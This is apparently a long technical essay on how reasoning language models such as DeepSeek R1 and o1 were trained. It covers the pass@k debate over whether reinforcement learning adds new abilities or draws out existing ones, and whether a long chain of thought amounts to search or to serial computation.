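The stages after R1-Zero took 46,000 GPU-hours, which brings the total to 147,000, or about 5.5% of the compute for pretraining. DeepSeek tested each version on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. Every version solved at least 98% of the easy problems, so they differed mainly on the harder ones.

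| Version | Medium problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 58.8% | 17.1% |
| R1 after stage 1 | 73.3% | 23.2% |
| R1 after stage 2 | 81.8% | 30.4% |
| R1 after stage 3 | 81.4% | 33.2% |
| R1 after stage 4 | 83.5% | 34.4% |

Accuracy on hard problems doubled, from 17.1% to 34.4%, while the base model's share of the total cost barely changed. The two imitation stages account for 8.9 points of the difference and the two reinforcement learning stages for 8.4. The first step in the table compares two separate branches from V3-Base, since R1 is not a continuation of R1-Zero. Stage 3, which repeats STaR's procedure on a large scale, added 2.8 points on hard problems to an already strong model.

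The recipe greatly improved programming at nearly constant compute, but it did not help everywhere. On the 2024 Chinese mathematics olympiad, R1-Zero scored 88.1% and R1 only 78.8%, and on GPQA Diamond the score fell from 75.8% to 71.5%. The extra stages also taught R1 to write readable answers, but it lost some of R1-Zero's skill in mathematics and science. DeepSeek's paper does not isolate the cause.

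It is hard to tell how much human knowledge contributed to the gain on programming. People chose the style of the examples and what to filter out, but they started from solutions that R1-Zero had found. None of the stages contains a hand-written method for solving programming problems, and most of the pipeline would carry over to an unrelated subject.

### Four explanations of the timing

If the ideas existed by 2022, something else must explain why reasoning models appeared only in 2024. Lambert gives three reasons: base models had become good enough, mathematics and code offered clean rewards, and training had become stable. It may also be that nobody had seriously tried before then.

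Of the proposed ingredients, a strong base model has the most evidence behind it. DeepSeek's method failed on two weak models and worked on three stronger ones. V3-Base got 15.6% of AIME answers right before any reinforcement learning, more than GPT-4o did after all its training. Lambert says several sources date the first suitable base models to around 2024. The results from Bansal's team limit this explanation to hard problems. Reinforcement learning could probably have raised scores on school mathematics in 2021, but a rise from 2% to 18% would have impressed few people when a larger model could do better without it.

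The lack of checkable problems explains less of the delay, at least in mathematics. GSM8K was available from 2021, people had been collecting competition problems with known answers for much longer, and a program to compare two numbers was always easy to write. Checkable programming problems took more work. DeepSeek gathered 7,655 problems from two contest websites that do not publish their test cases, so it had an earlier language model write programs to generate tests. It then used correct submissions to remove faulty tests and incorrect submissions to find tests that caught mistakes. A good verifier for code therefore depended partly on already having a good language model.

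Stability was a less fundamental obstacle. PPO dates from 2017, and anyone could have set λ to 1 long before Hu and colleagues did. But people did not know that this setting mattered, and they had little reason to investigate it while models wrote short answers.

The software for generating long answers improved as well. Interconnects' *An unexpected RL Renaissance* describes the infrastructure as far better than during the first wave of reinforcement learning on language models, which used human preferences. DeepSeek generated its answers with vLLM, a program released in 2023, and ran slow answer checks alongside other work so that chips did not sit idle. Generating answers takes more compute than updating the model. Lambert reports that it took 5 to 14 times as much for the open model Olmo 3.

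R1-Zero's reinforcement learning cost about $202,000, which many organisations could have afforded if they already had a strong base model. This gives some support to the idea that nobody had tried the method earlier. However, OpenAI's RLSlow project had convincing results by mid-2023, more than a year before the public saw the method work, so the 2024 date partly reflects a delay in publication.

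But weak base models may also be why researchers didn't pursue the method earlier. A sensible researcher tests a new method on a small model first, and DeepSeek's small models gave no sign that the method would work, so anyone who stopped there would have recorded a failure. DeepSeek continued, and says it was running experiments on Qwen2-Math-7B before o1 launched. Another Chinese reasoning model, Kimi 1.5, appeared on the same day as R1 in January 2025. An ingredient that had become widely available explains why separate teams succeeded at nearly the same time better than one team's cleverness does, although both teams also knew by then that OpenAI had succeeded.

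Most likely, base models had to improve before hard problems could give a usable training signal, and stable training over long answers then determined who succeeded first. Nobody has published the direct test, which would be to train a base model from 2021 or 2022 on competition problems with a 2025 recipe. If that model failed, as DeepSeek's small models did, the improvement in base models would be the main reason the method worked only in 2024. That improvement came from more compute and better-chosen text, but these experiments do not separate the two effects.

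## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out those already in the model

If hard problems become trainable only once a base model can sometimes solve them, reinforcement learning may add little ability of its own. A model that solves a problem once in fifty tries already has the solution in some sense, and training might only make it produce that solution more often. Reinforcement learning would then reduce the search needed, because the model could find in one try what previously took fifty tries and a verifier. Most of the learning Sutton had in mind would have happened in pretraining, on text that people wrote. More reinforcement-learning compute would also stop helping once the model reliably produced the solutions it had previously found only occasionally.

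Reinforcement learning may instead let a model solve problems it could not have solved before in any practical number of tries. That would be learning in the same sense that AlphaZero learned chess.

### The pass@k test

Researchers try to separate these possibilities by giving the base model and the trained model the same number of attempts, k, at every problem. If training only promotes existing solutions, the base model should catch up as k grows. If training adds abilities, the trained model should keep its lead. The score is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all the problems. Nobody knows the success rates p exactly, so researchers draw n answers to each problem, count the c correct ones, and estimate its pass@k as

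1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong.

Suppose a test has two problems. Training raises the success rate on problem A from 10% to 90% and lowers it on problem B from 2% to 0%.

| k | Base model, A | Base model, B | Base model, average | Trained model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
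| 1 | 10.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 7.8% | 21.1% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 81.5% | 27.6% | 54.5% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 72.6% | 86.2% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 100.0% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 50.0% |

The trained model is far ahead at k = 1, but the base model overtakes it at k = 14. At k = 256, the base model solves nearly everything, while the trained model still solves only A. The base model is therefore the better choice for anyone who can run 256 attempts and has a verifier, and the trained model is better for everyone else.

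The zero in this example is a simplification. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model gives every possible token some probability, so no answer is strictly impossible. If the trained model's success rate on B were 0.01%, it would have only a 2.5% chance of solving B in 256 tries. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a true success rate of about 1%. The test therefore measures what a model can solve in a set number of tries, so claims that an ability is "in" a model depend on the number the researchers chose.

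### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues started the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). In mathematics, they compared the base models Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B with versions that other teams had trained by GRPO. Each model had up to 128 or 1,024 attempts at every problem, depending on the test. On all six sets of problems, the trained models solved more when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which contains many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Programming problems and mathematics problems with pictures showed the same pattern.

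The lists of solved problems are more informative than the averages. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on those problems and on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1, practice problems | pass@256, practice problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
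|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By step 150, pass@1 on new problems had more than doubled, while pass@256 had barely changed. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose only 3.2 points and pass@256 fell 4.4 points. The model was still improving quickly on its training problems, so part of the drop in pass@256 may come from training too many times on a small set of problems.

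The claim that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones is also a little too strong. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, the model trained with Reinforce++ scored about half a point above the base model at k = 256 on all three test sets. So small a difference is no evidence of new abilities, but the base model did not surpass the trained one in these tests.

The team used perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token, to argue that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. On two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model. But because perplexity is based on an average, it can stay low even when the base model is very unlikely to produce a few important tokens. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, and at ten of them the base model gives a probability of 1% to a token that the trained model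 gives 90%. The base model's perplexity for the answer is then less than 5% higher than if it had also given those ten tokens 90%, but the whole answer is about 10^19 times less likely.

The test can detect new abilities when a model gains them. Yue and colleagues also ran it on a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, and this model scored well above its base model at every k. It had learned from a larger model's reasoning, whereas reinforcement learning used only the model's own attempts.

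### Lucky guesses

A large k also rewards guessing. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random would have a pass@256 of 23% and a pass@1,024 of 64%. Language models guess better than that, because a half-finished solution often narrows the answer. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) makes the related criticism that pass@k gives most weight to problems a model solves very rarely. It proposes counting the problems a model solves in at least a chosen share of its attempts.

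In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by the DAPO recipe, and had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model check each chain of thought several times. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. With the stricter count, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to k = 1,024. Its lead was much smaller on two easier tests, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

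Wen and colleagues argue that GRPO reinforces sound reasoning the same way it reinforces a habit of checking. Nobody grades the reasoning itself, but sound chains of thought become more likely on average as long as they end in the right answer more often than flawed ones do.

Guessing cannot fully explain the base models' recovery. Yue and colleagues saw base models catch up in programming too, where guessing a program that passes a full set of tests is nearly impossible. They also checked by hand the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 problems with a success rate below 5%, and at least one chain of thought was sound for 24 of them. On the AIME, they could judge only six such problems, and five had a sound solution. Wen and colleagues checked far more answers, but their judge was a reasoning model and may have been biased toward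 reasoning written in a style like its own. Ordinary pass@k therefore probably overstates the base model's ability on the AIME, by an amount that nobody has measured well.

### Longer training

Another reply is that the trained models Yue and colleagues tested had not trained for long enough, or on enough kinds of problem. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argued this in 2025 with ProRL, a long run of GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate R1. They loosened the upper clipping limit, kept a penalty for drifting from a reference model, and periodically reset that reference model, so that the model in training would keep trying new approaches. They reported that the trained model solved problems the starting model could not, mainly in puzzles that the starting model was poor at.

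Wu and colleagues then tested ProRL with far more attempts, up to 16,384 per problem on some puzzles. Four of the paper's eight authors had also worked on ProRL, so this was not an attack from a rival camp. Across 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that its starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. Individual tasks went three ways:

- On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, training raised pass@1 from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.
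- On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL led by 28% to 4% on the first attempt and trailed by 30% to 40% at 1,024.
- On three other puzzles, including a planning task called BoxNet, ProRL still led at the largest number of attempts.

Longer training therefore enabled the model to solve some new problems, but it stopped solving more than three times as many that it had solved before. The starting model is a poor test of what pretraining alone provides, because it had already been trained on R1's answers and had learned much of what reinforcement learning might have taught it.

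Wu and colleagues also found that, on two tests, the number of problems a model could reach rose partway through training but ended below where it had started. A developer who tracks only pass@1 would miss this.

### Random and wrong rewards

If training mainly brings out abilities the model already has, the reward may not need to be correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only how they assigned the reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH.

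| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (each answer had a 50% chance of a reward) | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

"Spurious Rewards" (Shao et al., 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct rewards on the MATH-500 benchmark. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo models nearly always improved little or got worse.

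The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain from random rewards to clipping, which limits rare tokens more tightly and so favours what the model already tends to do. Without clipping, the updates would be expected to cancel out, because an answer's advantage is unrelated to its quality. Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. The share of its answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90% during training, whichever reward was used.

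The switch to code explains only part of the gain. Before training, the model was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% of the time when it did not. If it had switched to code in every answer and stayed equally accurate in each style, its score would have risen by 11.5 points, to 60.9%. Training with random rewards raised the score by 21.4 points.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, lists two other explanations. One is that the test was in Qwen's pretraining data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a test that could not have been in the pretraining data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The other is that any strong enough model can improve this way. In support of this, some researchers calculate that the clipping effect is too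 small to explain the gains, and they report gains on models outside the Qwen family. The review describes the question as open.

On the 2025 AIME, written after the model's training data ended, correct rewards still did clearly better than weak or false ones, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The experiment discredits large gains by Qwen models on old mathematics tests as evidence more than it discredits reinforcement learning.

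The same technique can also show when in training a model has abilities that reinforcement learning can bring out. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to copies of a model saved at successive points in its training. The earliest copies barely improved with either correct or random rewards. Later copies improved only with correct rewards, and with still later copies, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy. There seems to be a middle period in which a model is capable enough to learn from correct feedback but still needs it to improve.

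### Habits the base model already has

Reasoning models are known for checking their work and backing out of dead ends, but some models do this before reinforcement learning. Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, gave Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B the same reinforcement learning on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Qwen improved much more. Even before this training, it tended to check results, backtrack, set intermediate goals and work backwards from the target, which Llama rarely did. When the team first trained Llama on text rich in these habits, reinforcement learning then improved it about as much as Qwen.

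Because the researchers added the habits, this is evidence that the habits help cause the improvement. It also supports the view that reinforcement learning selects among behaviours that other training has supplied. But the habits are general. Checking a result works in chemistry as well as in arithmetic, so adding this habit does not build in knowledge of any subject.

Knowing how to check is still different from knowing when to. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to reproduce the effect of training by intervening while a base model wrote. GRPO had raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model used "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, against 0.3 for the base model, and began every answer with "Alright". These were the results of imitating it:

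| Intervention on the base model | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| Force "Wait" at set places | 4.5% |
| Force "Alright" as the first word | 13.2% |
| Use the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differ | 18.4% |

The last method borrowed only about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90% of the gain. In a sample of successful answers, three quarters of the changes were ordinary rewording, and words like "Wait" made up under 3%. Borrowing nearly doubled the length of the answers, so part of the recovered gain came from more inference-time compute.

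Most of the writing therefore came from the base model, but it could not have made the choices borrowed from the trained model on its own. When Zhang and colleagues forced "Alright" and then used the base model's own first choice at the points of disagreement, it scored only 14.7%. On pass@k with k = 256, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, which would usually be interpreted to mean that training added nothing. But the mixture solved 67.5%. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, while its lead over the base model narrowly misses significance. Training seems to have taught the model useful choices and, separately, made its answers less varied, and pass@k combines the two effects in one number.

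### Better sampling with no training

If the base model already contains the right solutions, a good enough way of sampling them should replace reinforcement learning. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Their method samples each answer with probability proportional to P^α, where P is the probability that the base model writes that whole answer. With α = 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

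Raising the probabilities of whole answers to a power differs from lowering the temperature. Lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a model more predictable, sharpens the probabilities of each token separately. Suppose the first token can be X, with probability 0.6, or Y, with probability 0.4. X leads to six equally likely answers, each with an overall probability of 0.1, and Y leads to a single answer. Raising the token probabilities to the fourth power favours X by about 5 to 1. Raising the probabilities of whole answers to the fourth power favours Y by about 43 to 1, because Y leads to the model's most likely answer. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) describes the second effect as a preference for tokens with a few very likely continuations over tokens with many less likely ones.

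The method can't list every possible answer, so it writes one, rewrites part of it, and keeps or rejects the change according to how likely the new version is. It repeats this many times. Karan and Du report that, without training or a verifier, the method's accuracy on a single final answer matches and sometimes exceeds that of reinforcement learning. It needs much more computation on every question, though *Power-SMC* (2026) reaches similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

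Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce this on harder problems. With answers capped at 8,192 tokens, the method added 2.4 to 3.5 points on MATH-500 for three base models, or 18% to 27% of what reinforcement learning added. On the AIME it gave no consistent gain, and more of the answers broke off or became repetitive. Sharpening makes the model's most likely answer even more likely. This helps on problems that are easy for the model, where that answer is often right, but can hurt on hard ones, where it may be a common mistake.

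The success on easier problems fits the idea that training reduces the need for search, since on those problems computation used when answering can replace some of the computation used for learning. The failure on the AIME suggests that reinforcement learning does more than sharpen what the model can already do, at least under the settings Zhang and colleagues used.

### Tasks the base model almost never solves

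The clearest test is a task at which the base model always fails. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built such a task from Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for it, so these programs could not have been in any model's pretraining data. Qwen3-4B-Instruct made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles and solved none. After 12,800 failed attempts, its average success rate was very probably below 0.03%.

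Ordinary GRPO failed because every group of answers contained only failures. The team then rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed. This stopped helping after about 100 steps, when fewer than 1% of programs passed every test, but these few successes were enough for all-or-nothing rewards to work. The success rate barely changed for about another 450 steps, then rose sharply, and the model eventually solved all 100 puzzles.

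This is hard to describe as bringing out a solution the model already had. The extra ingredient was partial credit, which requires no knowledge of how to solve the puzzles and would work for any program with several tests. But the model learned one narrow family of puzzles, from 742 examples. In other experiments by the same team, trained models could solve harder versions of familiar problems but mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of idea. *OMEGA* (2025) found the same in mathematics, where accuracy on problems needing a new strategy stayed near zero after training.

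Teaching a model to combine skills it already has falls somewhere between adding an ability and bringing one out, and the evidence on it conflicts. Lifan Yuan and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning can teach a model to chain known skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) reported that this worked only if the model had first seen worked examples of two-part problems. Reinforcement learning then extended the skill to problems of three to five parts, but it achieved nothing without the examples, even though the model could do each part separately. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needs the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems rose to 69%, compared with 40% after training on single problems.

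Other work in 2026 tested agents, which are models that use tools over several steps. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained an agent to answer questions that take two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. Out of 100 such questions, the trained agent solved 5 that the base agent had missed in 64 attempts, and missed 1 that the base agent had solved. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The split was also 5 to 1 on questions with two independent searches. The combined split of 10 to 2 is less likely to be due to chance, but it is still modest evidence for the paper's conclusion that reinforcement learning teaches agents new capabilities. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. The trained agent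 was much more efficient, but sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model could not solve the same questions with more attempts.

The narrowing may also depend on the training method. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed the training objective, and in most of its experiments the trained model kept a higher pass@k than the base model even at very large k, while models trained with GRPO did not. The model's earlier training matters too. In *RL Excursions During Pre-Training*, reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics. When the researchers first trained the same model to imitate worked solutions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@32.

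Cheng, Huang and colleagues come closest to reconciling these results. They gave their Qwen model 1,024 attempts at problems of many kinds, before and after training it on mathematics. In mathematics, pass@1 usually rose and pass@1,024 fell. On BoxNet, where the base model rarely succeeded, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. Their theory that training shifts a model between strategies can explain both results. The model can solve new problems when training makes a rare but effective strategy more common, but it can no longer solve some others if training suppresses the strategy they require.

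They also compared strategies directly by sampling 16 answers per question from each model. Training cut the average number of strategies per question from 3.2 to 2.7, yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared among the base model's 16. On one programming question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster binary search. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the base model lacks a strategy, because a strategy it uses 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of such sets.

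In November 2026, *What Broke & Why* again found the original pattern on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, with pass@1 rising by 2.1 points and pass@64 falling from 66.7% to 63.3%. It concluded that reinforcement learning lets a model solve essentially no new problems. This conclusion fits short training runs on mathematics, which is heavily represented in these models' pretraining data. It is wrong in general, because the Manufactoria model learned to solve puzzles that its starting model had failed 12,800 times.

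### New mathematical proofs

By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that no person had proved. This shows that such systems can do more than repeat solutions from their training text, and a computer-checked proof can't be a lucky guess. But it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because the systems combine a large base model with a great deal of reinforcement learning and inference-time compute. To measure that contribution, a developer would have to give the base model the same tools and the same number of attempts at the same theorem, and no developer has published that comparison.

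The question itself has a weakness, because the same training can seem to bring out an existing ability on short problems and add a new one on long proofs. Suppose a solution depends on a series of decisions, and the base model makes each one correctly half the time, while the trained model does so 95% of the time. For a problem with three decisions, the base model succeeds on one try in eight and will almost certainly solve it within 64 attempts. A pass@k test would suggest that training had only brought out an existing ability. For a proof with fifty decisions, the trained model succeeds about once in 13 tries and the base model about once in 10^15. The base model could already make each decision correctly, but no practical amount of sampling from it would find the whole proof. In Sutton's terms, training has achieved something that this simple kind of search could not.

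## Whether a long chain of thought is a form of search

The odds of one in 10^15 assume separate tries, in which a failed proof does nothing to help the next one. A model that writes one long text can do better. If it chose wrongly half the time but recognised each mistake immediately and tried again, it would get through all fifty decisions in about 100 attempts. Whether reasoning models work like this bears on the first premise of the argument for confirmation, that they improved through search as well as learning. A longer chain of thought uses more compute, but compute can help without being used for search.

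### What search means in Sutton's examples

Deep Blue and AlphaZero had explicit candidates (their own possible moves and the opponent's replies), a way to evaluate the resulting positions, and a procedure for deciding which lines to explore. More compute lets such a program examine more lines and follow them further. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, took around 30 seconds over a move. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown recalls that without that time it played noticeably worse than the best humans. He adds that thinking for longer helps when a right answer is much easier to recognise than to produce. It helps with a Sudoku, because anyone can check a finished grid, but it doesn't help someone name the capital of Bhutan if they don't already know it.

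The table compares five ways of spending compute on a question with Sutton's examples.

| Method | Candidates | Evaluation | Effect of earlier results on later effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Separate complete answers | Agreement among the answers | None |
| Best of many samples | Separate complete answers | A verifier | None |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Branches of a tree of partial solutions | A value model or finished attempts | More effort on branches that have scored well |
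| One long chain of thought | Attempts within the text, if there are any | The model's own judgment | The model rereads its text and may change course |
| A team of agents | The agents' attempts | Tests, or other agents | Depends on who coordinates them |

Majority vote is the weakest case of search because it compares candidates only for agreement, which doesn't test whether an answer is right. Choosing the best of many samples with a verifier meets the definition, though it is the crudest form of search. Before o1 appeared, Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each ARC-AGI puzzle and checked them against the puzzle's worked examples. This scored 43%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), while GPT-4o on its own scored at most 9%.

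Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used, is the standard example of search. Unlike plain sampling, it can abandon a bad start after a few poor results and use the saved computation on other options. What kind of search a team of agents performs, if any, depends on how the team is organised. Agents that work separately on the same problem are effectively doing best-of-many sampling. If a coordinator reads their failed attempts and decides which approach to pursue next, the process is close to tree search. But if each agent writes a different part of one large program, the team is dividing labour without comparing candidates.

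The single chain of thought is the hardest to classify because any candidates, evaluations or procedure it has are all in the text the model writes, and no programmer specified them.

### Guesses about how o1 worked

The day after o1's launch, ARC Prize speculated that the model was searching or backtracking over its reasoning as it answered. One clue was that OpenAI's chart showed accuracy rising in a straight line against the logarithm of the compute used to answer. Greenblatt's accuracy had risen the same way with the number of programs, and ARC Prize notes that brute-force searches generally produce curves like this. But the shape is weak evidence of search, because OpenAI's chart for reinforcement learning has it too, and that compute went into changing the model's parameters.

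The Alignment Forum essay that credits o1 with supplying the bitter lesson's missing piece, from December 2024, does not suppose that o1 ran a search program. It argues that reinforcement learning had made the model better at an implicit search inside its chain of thought, and that this was the simplest way to get search into a language model. Its four hypotheses, which draw on a talk by Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter, concern how a verifier might have helped in training:

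1. **Filtering.** The model makes many attempts, and the developer trains it to imitate those that the verifier passes.
2. **Step rewards.** A process reward model, which is a trained model that scores each step of a solution, supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.
3. **Guided search.** A verifier steers the writing itself, for example through Monte Carlo tree search, and the model then learns from the solutions this finds.
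4. **Splicing.** The developer joins failed attempts to a successful one with a phrase such as "wait, that's wrong", and trains the model on the result.

According to the essay, filtering probably wasted too much compute, and Rush favoured step rewards. The essay described guided search as the most exciting option and perhaps the best explanation of backtracking, but also as very complex, with little success in open research. Splicing seemed unlikely because OpenAI's researchers had said that the model learned to backtrack on its own.

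Published evidence soon favoured a method close to filtering. R1-Zero's verifier checked only finished answers, although DeepSeek also used the failed attempts, which filtering discards. Kimi 1.5 also used no tree search, value models or process reward models. These two models show that a simple method was enough, but not whether o1 used it.

### The case for implicit search

The o1 team's recollections fit the simple account. Hunter Lightman, who had earlier led OpenAI research on process reward models, told Sequoia Capital that the company had built several bespoke systems for mathematics, and that a model trained with the new method outscored all of them. Lightman had doubted that a model which only predicts the next token would ever backtrack, but in its chains of thought this one sometimes got stuck, marked a step as wrong and tried another approach. Brown said that the team had long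 discussed how to produce such behaviour, and that it appeared when they let the model think for longer, which they had tried only as a baseline.

A chain of thought that contains an approach, a criticism of it and a new approach has all three elements of search. DeepSeek describes reinforcement learning as encouraging "in-context search". Nobody has to specify what counts as a candidate, so the same procedure can work on a proof, a program or a crossword clue. By contrast, Brown points out that Monte Carlo tree search worked well for Go but not for poker.

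Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, work out when a search of this kind beats independent sampling. In their model, a solution is a path through a tree of possible steps. After each failed attempt, the language model "reflects", which means that it marks one step as wrong. The marks stay in the text and make the model less likely to take those steps again:

score(a) = score₀(a) − η × n(a)

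Here score₀(a) is the base model's score for step a, on a logarithmic scale, and n(a) is the number of times the model has marked that step. η sets how strongly the model responds to a mark, and each mark divides the step's relative likelihood by e^η. In a version where marks are unreliable and fall on either the first wrong step or the last right one, the best η is log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance that a mark falls on the wrong step. A model that marks the wrong step 80% of the time should therefore cut a marked step's relative likelihood to a quarter.

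The benefit depends on where in the solution the model marks its errors. In the proof with fifty decisions and two options at each, a model that always identified its first wrong decision, and never repeated it, would fail at most fifty times, because there is only one wrong option at each step of the right path. If it learned only that the whole attempt had failed, it could rule out just one path among about 10^15. Marking errors only in the second half of a solution is nearly as unhelpful. Wolf and colleagues prove that if the model marks only these late errors until it has eliminated all of them, its chance of a right first step does not improve during the first 2^(n/2) attempts, where n is the number of steps. For fifty steps, that is more than 33 million attempts.

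They also prove that rewarding a wrong step because it looks promising makes the model more likely to take it, which lowers the chance of a correct solution. Ruling out steps is safer, since wrongly rejecting one requires some extra attempts but leaves the rest of the tree open.

The theorem assumes that the model reliably avoids approaches it has already rejected, but real models often don't. Wolf and colleagues found that many failed chains of thought were loops in which the model kept returning to approaches it had already found to be wrong. A chess program can store every position it has examined, but a language model's only record is its own text, which grows longer and harder to use as the search continues.

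In tests on real models, they cut chains of thought on the 2025 AIME at intervals of about 1,000 tokens and had a 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained to imitate R1, finish the answer many times from each point. In chains that ended correctly, the success rate generally rose, with some reversals. In chains that ended wrongly, it fluctuated but stayed low. Most self-corrections changed the success rate little, some lowered it, and a few raised it a great deal. The team interprets this as the model shifting probability among competing solutions. But an ordinary calculation error would also lower the success rate, and noticing the error would raise it again, so the pattern suggests search but could arise without any comparison of alternatives.

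### The case for serial computation

A long chain of thought could also help for a reason unrelated to search. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, has a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. It can therefore do only a fixed number of operations in sequence before it writes a token, however large its layers are. If it writes down an intermediate result, the next pass through the layers can start from there.

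Some problems need many consecutive operations but involve no choices. For example, starting with 3, squaring repeatedly and keeping only the last three digits each time gives 9, 81, 561, 721 and so on. Each number depends on the previous one, with no candidates to compare or dead ends to abandon, so a chain of thought that lists the numbers is a calculation rather than a search.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which small transformers were trained on three similar tasks: repeated squaring, combining a series of permutations, and evaluating a logic circuit. The networks succeeded with a chain of thought once they had more than a few layers, but without it they needed a huge number of layers or failed altogether. A shallow network did not need a chain of thought for the comparison task, modular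 addition, which a network can do in parallel.

Li, Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes T intermediate tokens can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that without intermediate steps, such models can solve only a small class of problems called TC⁰, which circuits of a fixed depth can solve. If the number of steps can grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, the models can solve everything in the class P, roughly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) generalises from such results. It argues that more parallel computation will not be enough for reasoning and planning, and it attributes the success of chains of thought to the serial steps they add.

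These theorems concern what a model could compute with some setting of its parameters, and training may not find that setting. They also don't exclude search. A program that tries options and backtracks is a series of consecutive operations, so a model with enough serial steps can run such a program. Every chain of thought provides serial computation, which a model might use for search or for something else.

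Extra tokens can help even when they contain no reasoning. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau and Merrill (2024) trained transformers to solve two hard algorithmic tasks while writing only dots before the answer. The models could not solve these tasks when they answered immediately, but they needed special, detailed supervision to learn to use the dots. Newer models benefit without such training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports Greenblatt's finding that 300 tokens of counting raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that chain three facts together.

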